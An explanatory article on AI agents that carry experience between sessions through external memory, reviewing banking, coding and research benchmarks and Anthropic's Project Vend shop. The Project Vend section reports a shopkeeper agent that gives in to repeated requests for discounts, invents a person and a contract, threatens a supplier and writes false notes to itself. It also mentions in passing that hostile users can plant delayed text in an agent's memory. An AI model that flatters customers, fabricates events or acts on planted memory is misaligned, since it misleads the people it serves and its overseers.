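# AI agents that learn from one deployment to the next: the evidence and its limits

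## How an agent with a fixed model carries experience forward

A persistent AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that keeps records of its past work and uses them in later jobs. In most such agents, the model never changes. What the agent learns is stored outside the model, in files or a database, and has no effect until software adds it to the model's input. Coding assistants that remember a project's conventions and chatbots with a "memory" feature work this way. Whether this can replace the kind of learning a new employee does is disputed.

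Suppose an online shop runs an assistant that handles refunds every day. The assistant is built around a language model, a large neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random and which the developer adjusts little by little during training. The model handles text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, and its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. According to Transformer's January 2026 explainer *Teaching AI to learn*, several models by then had context windows of one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels.

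A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when it works towards a goal in repeated steps, using tools and reading their results. For example, it might request a customer's order from the shop's database, check the return policy, issue the refund, and write the email. The harness, which some authors call the scaffold, is everything around the model that makes this possible: instructions, tools, memory, checks, and the loop that runs it all. A session is one continuous run. When it ends, the harness clears the context window, and the next session starts from the same weights.

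Suppose that on Monday, after forty minutes of failed attempts, the assistant discovers that a refund on a gift card goes through only as a separate transaction. When another gift card refund comes up on Tuesday, the assistant will have to work this out again unless the harness saved a record of Monday's work and supplies it. In their survey *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) call an agent that resets like this "episodic". They call an agent "always-on" if its behaviour depends on state it built up earlier, even if it doesn't run continuously. "Persistent agent" is a plainer name for the same thing.

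### Why the weights stay frozen

Developers could train Monday's discovery into the model, but they rarely do this after release. The oldest reason is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights in a neural network contribute to many behaviours, so adjusting them to fit something new can severely damage older abilities. Training the refund model heavily on gift cards, for example, might make it worse at French or at spotting fraud. Researchers described the effect in small networks in the late 1980s, and Transformer reports some evidence that it may be worse in larger language models.

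Catastrophic forgetting has partial cures, which IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* sorts into three kinds: replaying old data alongside the new, limiting how much important weights can change, and adding fresh capacity for new skills. Specialists disagree about how much work remains. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Lampinen (2026), in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, argues that the field spent its effort on the wrong problems.

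Cost is another obstacle to changing a model's weights. Developers can make training cheaper by blending some old data into the new. An article in Transformer describes this practice, so it overstates the problem when it also says that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material. The cost of *running* a changed model may matter more, though people notice it less. A provider's chips work efficiently only when they use one set of weights to answer thousands of requests at once. In August 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, estimated that DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model, needs more than 2,400 simultaneous streams of text to use its hardware fully. Serving a single user with a private set of weights might take a hundred times as much computing. So even if an update for one small refund desk were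 free and worked perfectly, the updated model could be too expensive to run.

The last reason is testing. A developer evaluates one fixed set of weights before release, and the results apply only to that set. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who said at Davos in January 2026 that if a model keeps learning after deployment, all the earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single static model. If the refund model changed every night, someone would have to retest it after each change. The model would also be learning from customers, including some who want refunds they aren't owed.

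Freezing the weights only partly solves the testing problem, because an agent that keeps accumulating notes still behaves differently in June than it did in January. Ding and colleagues point out that the usual safety reasoning fails once stored material from the past can shape or authorise the next action, because that reasoning covers one episode at a time, checking for example that the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised.

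### Where the experience goes instead

*Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes in-weight learning, which changes the model's parameters, from in-context learning, where material in the context window changes the outputs but not the parameters. OpenAI first demonstrated in-context learning with GPT-3 in 2020. An agent with a frozen model can learn only in context, so every form of external memory is a way of deciding what text to put in the window.

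The most literal form of stored experience is the raw episode, an unedited record of what the agent saw and did on one task. For the gift card, that means the whole forty minutes, dead ends included. Raw episodes keep every detail, but they are long, and a few hundred of them will overflow any context window. The agent can instead keep them all in storage and fetch only the passages that resemble the task at hand. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it dates from work by Meta researchers in 2020. In consolidation, a model rewrites many episodes into shorter general lessons, such as "Refund gift cards as a separate transaction." An agent can also save a skill, which is a procedure, in text or code, that it loads when a task seems to call for it. For the gift card, the skill might be a script that splits the order and issues both refunds.

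Adapters fall between the two kinds of learning. An adapter is a small set of extra trainable weights added to the frozen ones, commonly using low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer compares the size of an adapter to that of a short phone video, and judges that adapters handle small updates well but large changes of skill badly. Google's Titans design (December 2024) also keeps the core model frozen, but adds a small memory network that updates its own weights during use. Dorovatas and colleagues object that such designs move catastrophic forgetting into a different component instead of removing it. They also object to stored text, because it either grows without limit or has to be compressed, which may discard something critical.

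### Writing, retrieving, using

Any external memory depends on three steps. An item must be written to the memory store, the saved material that later sessions can read. It must then be retrieved at the right moment, and the model must use it well.

When an agent writes to memory, the simplest failure is leaving out something that mattered. Patel (2025) describes this happening in his work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which periodically compresses a long session into a summary. The agent would often undo an optimisation they had worked hard for, because the summary had left out the explanation for it. Ding and colleagues describe a failure that is harder to catch, in which consolidation can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs while the summary still scores well on general tests of recall. The agent can also record something false. It might record that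 Monday's refund went through because it split the order, when the real reason was that the payment system had come back up. And a hostile user can use an ordinary session to plant text that takes effect weeks later.

Retrieval can miss relevant items or fetch irrelevant ones. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* criticizes Claude's memory feature for routinely bringing in unrelated context, such as connecting a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. An old summary can also outrank newer evidence just because its wording matches the query better. Loading everything instead doesn't solve the problem, since Dorovatas and colleagues note that performance degrades and computing costs rise as the context grows.

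Even when the agent retrieves the right note, the model may ignore it or follow it where it no longer applies. For example, if the shop changes its payment provider, the old note about gift cards stays in the agent's memory, and nothing marks it as expired. Skills are riskier than notes here because the agent executes them. Ding and colleagues give the example of an agent that takes a procedure distilled from one success and replays it in a situation it doesn't fit.

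A final score alone can't tell a designer which stage to repair. If an agent botches a refund on Tuesday, the note it stored on Monday may have been wrong, may not have been retrieved, or may have been retrieved but had no effect, and the score would be the same in each case. Across the 435 works that Ding and colleagues coded, more research effort goes into accumulating and retrieving stored material than into correcting it, reversing its effects or deleting it.

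### The dispute over continual learning

Researchers use "continual learning" to mean the ability to keep adding knowledge and skills without losing the old ones. Patel called the lack of this ability in AI models a "huge huge problem" in an essay of 2 June 2025 that did much to make it a subject of public debate. After perhaps a hundred hours of building small tools for his podcast, he found that models performed many tasks at a level of five out of ten and didn't improve, whereas his human editors did. He compares this to a saxophone lesson in which each student gets one attempt, then leaves and writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument. He argues that no amount of notes would teach someone to play this way. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as well as a human does.

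In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) expected laboratories to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but he expected the human-level version to take another 5 to 10 years. In August 2026 he still held that AIs could not do whole jobs as competently as people if all they could do was write files from session to session.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on 25 November 2025, for a more conceptual reason. He told Patel that people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. On this view, developers should build a mind that can learn any job, like a very bright fifteen-year-old, and its deployment would include a period of trial and error. He appears not to have revised this view.

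Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had already answered Patel's complaint on 30 July 2025, in a podcast interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He said ten million Nobel laureates who could not absorb any new information would still make a lot of breakthroughs in biology. He thought the problem was probably "not as difficult as it seems". He said reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, and more reinforcement learning had overcome it. He mentioned "maybe some evidence" that continual learning would be solved the same way, but did not say what the evidence was. His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" during 2026, as Transformer quoted him in January of that year. Douglas too appears not to have revised his forecast, and the year has a few weeks left. In August, Patel was still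 writing about continual learning in the future tense, and Pathways AI described what existed as harnesses and text files.

Amodei gave a more specific position in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei*. He said that broad training and in-context learning might be enough on their own, and that there was also a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. But one of the routes he listed was a longer context window, which Patel doesn't count as a solution. Their forecasts are less opposed than they sound because they are partly about different things.

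Others think the weights can mostly be left alone. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, expects that continued scaling will yield something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". In practice, an agent would finish a job, write a few short notes to keep always in view and a longer set of documents to consult when needed, and read both next time. Every few months, a better model would take over the files and tidy them up. Patel's mid-2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, fairly states the strongest form of this argument, asking why six months of experience couldn't fit into the context window if that is how long an employee needs to become useful. He replies that an ever-growing context won't scale across millions of users, and that compressing experience into weights is part of what lets a learner generalise. Dorovatas and colleagues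 would do both, with fast learning in external memory and occasional, careful updates to the core model.

Much of this depends on how much of a job can be written down. An agent can record the gift-card rule in a sentence, but perhaps not a feel for which customers are lying. Amodei pointed out that engineers seldom complain that a coding agent hasn't worked at the company for a year, since the agent can read the code. Patel answered that code is a special case, because a codebase already serves as external memory and few other jobs have one. Both seem right about their own examples.

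Experiments can settle parts of that question. They can first test whether experience helps at all, and the fair comparison is with a no-memory baseline, the same agent without its stored experience. Researchers call it negative transfer when stored experience makes performance on a new task, or with a new model, worse than having none. Experiments can also test whether stored knowledge stays true when a model repeatedly rewrites it and when the world changes. The difficult case is a silent change, where a tool starts behaving differently but the old method still produces no error. Finally, because companies replace their models every few months, experiments can test whether notes or skills written by one model help another.

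## Agents that improved with experience: banking, coding and research tests

The clearest evidence that an agent can learn on the job with frozen weights comes from simulated customer service at a bank. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) put an agent through the same 97 customer requests four times, and compared versions that could keep notes between attempts with one that couldn't. The versions with notes improved a great deal. But the test's design made learning easier than it usually is, so the improvement may not fully carry over to a real job.

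### A bank with 698 documents

The requests belong to τ-bench, a set of tests from the AI company Sierra in which an agent talks to a customer played by a language model and edits records in a database. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added the banking tasks in March 2026. The agent starts knowing none of the bank's rules and has to find them by searching 698 documents, which are also the only place that mentions 51 tools it may need. On average, a task draws on 18.6 documents and takes 9.5 tool calls.

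In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a bank card. Given the card's policy and transaction history, the agent has to cancel it instead. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one, so an agent that froze the card fails, even if it was quick and courteous.

The best model passed 25.5% of the tasks when the benchmark came out. When Shi and colleagues gave models exactly the documents they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%. Much of the difficulty is therefore in applying the rules to a particular customer, which human employees learn with practice.

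### What the agent wrote down

Tablan and colleagues ran most of their experiment on Mistral Large, a model whose weights anyone can download. Their no-memory baseline could search all the bank's documents but kept nothing from one conversation to the next, so any gain from memory came on top of ordinary document search. The "experience" condition added a memory store and, after each conversation, one bit of feedback on whether the database ended up correct. The "instruction" condition also gave the agent the correct sequence of actions when it failed. In a real company, the one-bit feedback might come from a customer confirming that the problem has gone away, and the correct actions might come from a senior colleague's resolution of the ticket.

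The store started empty. Every task had its first trial before any task had its second, so the agent dealt with dozens of other customers before the same one came back. After each conversation, the model used the transcript and feedback to write a rule in the form "WHEN (situation) THEN (action)." For the lost wallet, the rule might be "WHEN a customer with this card and this transaction history asks for a freeze, THEN cancel the card." If the agent was told only that it had failed, it could write only a warning, "WHEN this happens, do NOT do that," because its instructions forbade it to guess the right answer. If two customers looked alike but needed different actions, the agent could merge their rules into one with a branch, as long as each branch depended on something a future agent could observe.

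The agent had to call a search tool to get these rules, because the harness never added them to the context window automatically. But the first message of every conversation came with a reminder to use the tool.

### The gains

The benchmark's usual measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent passes a task in all k attempts. If the agent passes c of a task's four trials, the task contributes C(c, k) / C(4, k), the share of possible groups of k trials that contain only passes. Pass^1 is therefore the average success rate. For larger k, the measure suits an agent that never changes but penalises one that learns. A task that the agent fails once and then passes three times contributes 3/4 to pass^1, 1/2 to pass^2, 1/4 to pass^3 and 0 to pass^4. All three versions of Mistral Large scored 0.031 on pass^4.

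Tablan and colleagues therefore added a hold rate, the probability that an agent passes a task given that it passed the same task in the previous trial.

| Model and condition | pass^1 | Tasks passed at least once (of 97) | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 0.064 | 13 | 0.61 |
| Mistral Large, verdicts only | 0.103 | 16 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large, corrections | 0.170 | 32 | 0.65 |
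| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 0.248 | 40 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrections | 0.397 | 62 | 0.83 |

Mistral Large passed 25 of 388 conversations without memory, 40 with verdicts alone (1.6 times the baseline) and 66 with corrections (2.6 times). The gain in pass rate from corrections is secure, with a 95% interval of 5.7 to 15.7 percentage points. The interval for verdicts is 0.8 to 7.2 points, so the true gain could be very small. With corrections, Mistral Large also did better after the first trial, as it should if it was learning from experience. It passed 9 tasks on the first trial, then 18, 16 and 23, while the baseline stayed flat. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, went from 26 to 48.

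Even an agent without memory has a hold rate, because tasks it finds easy today will still be easy tomorrow. For Mistral Large, that baseline is 0.61, and corrections raised the rate only to 0.65. With corrections, the model passed tasks it had never passed before, but not dependably. With verdicts alone, it picked up few new tasks and mostly became steadier at those it could already do.

Mistral Large, given corrections, passed 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline never solved. This is the most eye-catching result but also the least reliable. The 84 are the tasks that one baseline run happened to fail four times, and another run of the same baseline would probably pass a few of them by luck. The agent passed 13 of the 22 only once. It passed three on the first trial, before it had written any rule about them. Only four of the 22 follow the pattern that learning should produce, one failure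 and then three passes. The average success rate, which doesn't have this flaw, more than doubled.

### Learning, or looking up the answer?

One objection is that the agent repeated the same tasks, which would be cheating on an ordinary benchmark. The maintainers of Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because its file of worked examples contained tasks from the test. Corrections make the objection stronger, because the agent had to copy the decisive actions into its rule word for word, and the harness rejected any rule that left out a critical product name or amount. The memory store therefore held at least the core of the answer by the second trial.

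Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent still has to recognise the case, because each rule describes a situation, the memory system has no access to the customer's hidden script, and the simulated customer behaves a little differently each time. That is fair, since support desks do get the same problems again and reusing an earlier fix is a real part of the job. They also argue that these stores helped a different model, which a mere cache of answers wouldn't do. This is less convincing, since any model can read an answer written in plain English.

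The first round gave no clear evidence that a lesson from one customer helped with another, although by its end the store held lessons from most of the other tasks. Mistral Large passed 9 tasks with corrections and 5 with verdicts, against 6 for the baseline, and Sonnet 5 passed 26, against a baseline of 22. These differences are not statistically significant. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on a different rule, and they say they did not measure generalisation to new kinds of task. They may be right about the cause, but in that case the experiment shows that the agents can remember cases and provides little evidence that they became more skilled.

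The agents also failed often even when the answer was in the store. On its fourth trial, Mistral Large still failed 74 of the 97 tasks, and Sonnet 5 failed 49. Some tasks take as many as 33 tool calls, and one rule may not be enough to complete them. The published scores don't distinguish failures to find a rule from failures to apply it correctly.

The feedback in this experiment was always correct, whereas real customers hang up without saying whether the fix worked, or blame the agent for something else. Wrong feedback would do lasting damage, because the agent records a success as a "verified rule" and its instructions forbid it to contradict or weaken such a rule later. The memory system has separate mechanisms for pruning notes and settling conflicts between them, but they were never needed to recover from bad feedback in this experiment.

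That system, Spark, is a product of The Memory Company, where all three authors work. Each condition ran only once. To their credit, the authors published the harness, the data and the outcome of every trial, without which much of the criticism above would not be possible.

Better models have meanwhile raised scores on the same tasks by at least as much. The update to Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5, and in early December 2026 Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page listed Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%. The test set-ups differ, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with Sonnet 5's 0.397. A company might benefit from both a better model and memory, but it isn't yet known how much memory adds to a model that already passes half the tasks.

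### Swapping notes

After the main experiment, Tablan and colleagues froze the notes each model had built from corrections and let the other model read them. Mistral Large rose from 0.064 without memory to 0.289 with Sonnet 5's notes, a gain of 0.224. Sonnet 5, which was much stronger without memory, still rose from 0.248 to 0.314 with Mistral's notes, a gain of 0.066.

Mistral Large also scored higher with Sonnet's notes than the 0.170 it scored with its own. But the 0.170 includes a first trial with an almost empty store, so that comparison overstates the benefit of Sonnet's notes. On its fourth trial, with its own store nearly complete, Mistral Large passed 23 of 97 tasks, or 0.237. Sonnet 5 scored 0.495 on its fourth trial with its own notes, compared with 0.314 with Mistral's. Both models therefore seem to do better with Sonnet's notes, although both writers had access to the same corrections.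 For Mistral Large the difference is about five tasks, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Both models were also working on the tasks that the notes came from. Notes don't always work this well after a change of model, and two models on one benchmark are too few to tell how often they do.

### When every task is new

Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues at Apple and UC San Diego avoided the problem of repeated tasks in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (17 November 2026). They gave an agent a stream of different tasks from one environment and scored it on each task before it could learn from that task, so earlier tasks could help only if they had something in common with the new one. They also compared learning in context with learning in weights, and tried the combination that Dorovatas and colleagues recommend.

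They built four of these environments, which they call worlds, with 109 tasks in all:

- 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library, from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified
- 21 file-handling tasks in AppWorld, a simulated suite of apps
- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a laboratory that the agent operates by typing commands
- 44 faulty queries to one financial database, from the benchmark BIRD-Critic

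The model was Qwen3.5-9B, which is small by current standards. For learning in context, the harness replayed up to about 76,000 tokens of raw episodes from earlier tasks, with their outcomes. For learning in weights, the researchers trained an adapter with GRPO. In this method, the agent attempts a task 16 times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average reward more likely. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five task orderings. Its memory columns use the policy that did best overall, which kept only successful episodes and stopped adding them once the space was full.

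| World | No learning | Memory only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xarray (SWE-bench) | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| AppWorld | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| ScienceWorld | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| BIRD database | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Mean | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

Most of the gain came from memory, which raised the mean from 28.8% to 49.4%. With this policy, the agent beat the version without learning in all 20 combinations of world and task order. Training added 2.2 points, which is modest next to standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3, but it added 6.3 points when the memory also held failed episodes. The choice of training method mattered too. Self-distillation, in which the model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen a successful attempt or the grader's feedback, lowered the mean to 27.1% when used on its own.

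The agent's logs give some idea of why memory helped. In AppWorld, the agent almost stopped looking up how the apps work, presumably because the old episodes already contained that information. But it also began to skip checks that it still needed. In the database world, it increasingly submitted a repaired query without first running any query. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split an electricity bill of $119 between four people. One attempt with memory alone requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. With memory and GRPO together, the agent worked out $29.75 and read the requests back before submitting. It succeeded in all 16 attempts at that task, compared with 10 of 16 with memory alone.

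This is better evidence of generalisation than the banking study provides, but the 21 AppWorld tasks were still closely related, with three variants of each of seven templates. The agent also made 32 graded attempts at every task before moving on and could keep a successful one in its memory, whereas an agent handling real refunds gets one attempt.

Mirtaheri and colleagues got mixed results when they took memory that agents had built up in one world and gave it to the original model in another. Under both memory policies they tried, memory from each of the other three worlds raised success on the xarray bugs and lowered it in AppWorld, a case of negative transfer. They did not find the cause. One guess is that the untrained agent fixed so few xarray bugs, often running out of turns before it submitted anything, that even an unrelated example of finishing a job helped. In AppWorld it already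 passed more than half the tasks, so its success rate had further to fall. The transfer test used only one adapted agent per world and policy, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction was consistent.

### Research agents that got a head start

A 9-billion-parameter model has a lot of room to improve, but *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five much stronger agents. They worked on small machine-learning research projects, such as forecasting electricity demand or finding the equation behind a set of measurements, in streams of three to five related tasks with 30 minutes per task. The persistent version of each agent kept its whole session, including files, code and past results, while the reset version started every task from nothing. Each agent had 32 comparisons between the two versions, excluding the first task of each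 stream, when there was nothing yet to remember.

The main measure is the agent's best score so far on hidden test data, averaged over the 30 minutes. Scores run from 0 to 100 and count as zero until the agent submits something that works. An agent that submits working code early therefore gains a lot, even if another agent later catches up.

| Agent | Minutes to first valid solution, reset / persistent | Gain in average score over the 30 minutes | Gain in final score |
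|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 18.7 / 9.5 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.3 / 7.7 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.1 / 7.7 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.5 / 6.1 | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.2 / 8.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

All five agents reached a working solution sooner when they could remember earlier tasks, but only Sonnet 4.6 ended up with clearly better solutions. On average, the agents with memory led by 24.0 points after a quarter of the time and by 1.2 points at the deadline. When Qin and colleagues removed both the time to the first solution and its quality from the comparison, memory no longer gave any agent an advantage. The smaller gains in the table are also uncertain, because three repetitions with GPT-5.6 Sol gave gains in average score that differed by up to 7.14 points, more than that agent's whole gain.

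A head start is still useful when time or computing is short. But while the stronger model gained more in absolute terms in the banking test, here Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best without memory, finished slightly worse with it. The results probably differ because memory can supply a bank's private rules, which no model could work out from first principles, whereas a strong model already knows how to build a forecast.

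Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the memory mattered. On one stream of energy forecasts, agents started each task fresh but received cards summarising earlier findings, either from the same stream or from an unrelated one. Compared with no cards, relevant cards raised Sonnet 4.6's final score by 14.7 points and unrelated cards raised it by 14.9. For GPT-5.4 the gains were 5.0 and 4.8. The evidence is thin, with only four tasks per agent, and at least some of the unrelated cards came from other forecasting problems, so they may have included generally useful practices. But without the unrelated cards for comparison, the whole gain would have seemed to come from relevant experience.

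In one of their logs, an Opus 5 agent learned a sensible lesson and then overdid it. It began a stream by launching a large set of experiments and ran out of time before submitting anything. It then wrote itself a rule to save a valid answer within about three minutes, before any tuning. On a later task it followed the rule, trained a modest model on part of the data, made only two valid submissions and scored 0.978. The reset agent, which had no memory of the earlier failure, made eight valid submissions, combined eleven neural networks and scored 0.998. Other jobs were competing for the same machine during this stream, so the rule may not be the only cause of the lower score, but the change in behaviour is clear in the log.

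### Memory that lost to no memory

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *XferAgent*, report a less welcome result for memory methods in general. They tested their own method and five rivals on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps of searching, reading and calculating. The agents built their memories from a separate set of 165 questions, and those memories stayed fixed during the test of 301 new ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent without memory answered 48.17% correctly. Every rival method did worse:

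- ExpGraph: 47.51%
- AgentKB: 46.51%
- ReasoningBank: 46.18%
- Mem0: 44.85%
- LightMem: 41.86%

XferAgent, the new method, reached 52.16%.

ExpGraph answered two fewer questions correctly than the no-memory baseline, a gap too small to be meaningful, but LightMem's shortfall of 19 probably reflects a real difference. Li and colleagues also adapted the rival systems so that several agents could share memories, and the systems' own developers might have set them up better. With a different model, Qwen3-Next, AgentKB scored slightly above the no-memory baseline, and the other four rivals again scored below it. Memory looked more useful in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where AgentKB and ExpGraph reached 88.3% and XferAgent 88.7%, compared with 84.7% without memory. Chores resemble one another much more than GAIA questions do, so an old solution is more likely to fit.

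XferAgent led by 12 questions on GAIA, with one score per method. In a smaller test of 45 questions in the same paper, several changes of settings left the agent with exactly the same notes, yet its number of correct answers ranged from 21 to 26, which gives a sense of the noise. Li and colleagues also let XferAgent go over 165 questions three times, and the share it had solved at least once rose from 56.36% to 74.55%. But they gave the no-memory agent only one attempt, and three attempts would have raised its total too.

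If the lead on GAIA is real, it seems to depend on how the method selects its notes. XferAgent records whether the agent succeeded each time a note was in its prompt, and gives priority to notes with a good record. When Li and colleagues switched off this use of past results, accuracy fell to 48.17%, the same as for the agent with no memory.

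## An AI agent running a shop for months

In most of those tests, a grader checked the agent's work after every task. A shopkeeper gets slower and less clear feedback, such as a shrinking bank balance or a complaint from a customer who just wants a discount. Anthropic's Project Vend had a Claude agent run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office in 2025. The shop lost money at first and later mostly stopped losing it, but people had rebuilt much of the harness in between, and there is little sign that the agent itself learned much.

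### The first month

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of June 2025 describes how an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for checkout. Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers, who were Anthropic employees messaging it on Slack. Its instructions were to make a profit and avoid bankruptcy. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, restocked the fridge and, without telling the agent, also acted as its wholesaler.

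Claudius could search the web, change prices at the checkout and write emails, although the email tool was simulated and couldn't reach the outside world. It also had tools for keeping notes, such as the shop's balance and projected cash flow, because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in the context window.

Claudius did parts of the job well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk, and it announced a "Custom Concierge" service after an employee suggested pre-orders for unusual items. But it lost money over the month, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

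### Mistakes that came back

The steepest drop in the shop's net value came from a purchase of tungsten cubes. An employee had asked for one as a joke, and other employees then wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without researching them, bought a large number of cubes, and sold them for less than it had paid.

Discounts lost the shop less money, but they are more informative about learning. Employees talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. One employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense when 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff. Claudius agreed and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

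Claudius received correct feedback in plain English, accepted it, and still repeated the mistake. Anthropic's report doesn't establish whether Claudius failed to write the decision down, failed to reread it, or read it and gave in to the next polite request anyway. Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made the model too willing to please. If so, even a perfect note might not have prevented this.

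One strange failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius described a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, a person who didn't exist. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed a contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address. The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

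Claudius then worked out that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting, also invented, at which security said someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to its puzzled customers and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what set the episode off or how the agent recovered. The false note happened to calm things down, but such notes are a worry for a persistent agent because an invented event looks just like a real one in its memory store. Another false note could record a payment that never arrived.

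Andon Labs saw similar behaviour elsewhere. By the time of its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had seven machines in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies, with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. It had tried six models, and none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though Andon Labs staff regularly stepped in.

One of those agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4, held a "happy hour" at which everything cost $1. A customer who saw nothing he wanted asked to buy credit for later, and the agent offered him $50 of credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent offered him $1,000 of credit for $1,000, then raised this to $50,000 of credit when he corrected it. Moments later, it let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit. Another customer ordered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

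When someone asked whether the happy hour was financially viable, the agent compared costs of about $493,345 with revenue of $40 and asked Andon Labs for guidance. It eventually cancelled the orders. Its message still listed the $1,000 as a major injection of cash, apparently forgetting that the customer had paid in credit. Andon Labs found that an agent often got back on track when a person reminded it of its profit goal, even though the goal was already in its instructions.

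### What people changed

The second phase used newer models and a much larger harness. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) follow-up of 18 December reports that the team kept changing the system throughout, so the two phases had no clear boundary.

| What people added | What Anthropic reported about it |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then Sonnet 4.5 | No separate estimate of the effect |
| A procedure for product requests: check the price and delivery time before answering | Among the most effective changes; prices and waiting times rose but became realistic |
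| A web browser and better research tools | Helped a lot |
| A database of customers, suppliers and orders | No separate estimate |
| An inventory that always shows what each item cost | No separate estimate; meant to prevent sales at a loss |
| Reminders, feedback forms, and links for collecting payment in advance | No separate estimate |
| Seymour Cash, a supervising "CEO" agent | Little help, and possibly a hindrance |
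| Clothius, an agent for custom merchandise | Successful, partly because its role was separate |
| Firmer prompts | Reduced unwise discounts |

Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London, although Anthropic joked that the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit on its most popular items.

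Judging the supervising agent, Cash, by a single measure would be misleading. After Cash was added, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which lose the shop the full price of an item, while a discount loses only part. Some nights Cash and Claudius chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". They ran on the same model, and Anthropic thinks Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius.

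Better procedures helped the agents little in situations nobody had foreseen. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Another time, Claudius accepted an unsupported claim about how a whole department had voted on a name for the CEO agent, and ended up announcing that an employee had been elected CEO of the business.

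Anthropic also let reporters at the Wall Street Journal test the set-ups from both phases. According to Futurism, an installation there with a shopkeeper agent and a CEO agent started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The second phase's improvements therefore seem to depend on customers who mostly want to buy things.

### The shops of 2026

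Anthropic's next experiment in commerce was a marketplace (*Anthropic's Three Experiments Letting Claude Do Business*, 2026), but the original shop kept running. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune in June 2026 that the office machine had been doing so well after six months that it was becoming boring, and that he didn't think humans could do much better now. The Fortune article (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, 2026) gives no figures to support this. The six-month point would have been around the end of 2025, when Anthropic was still saying that its agents needed a great deal of human support.

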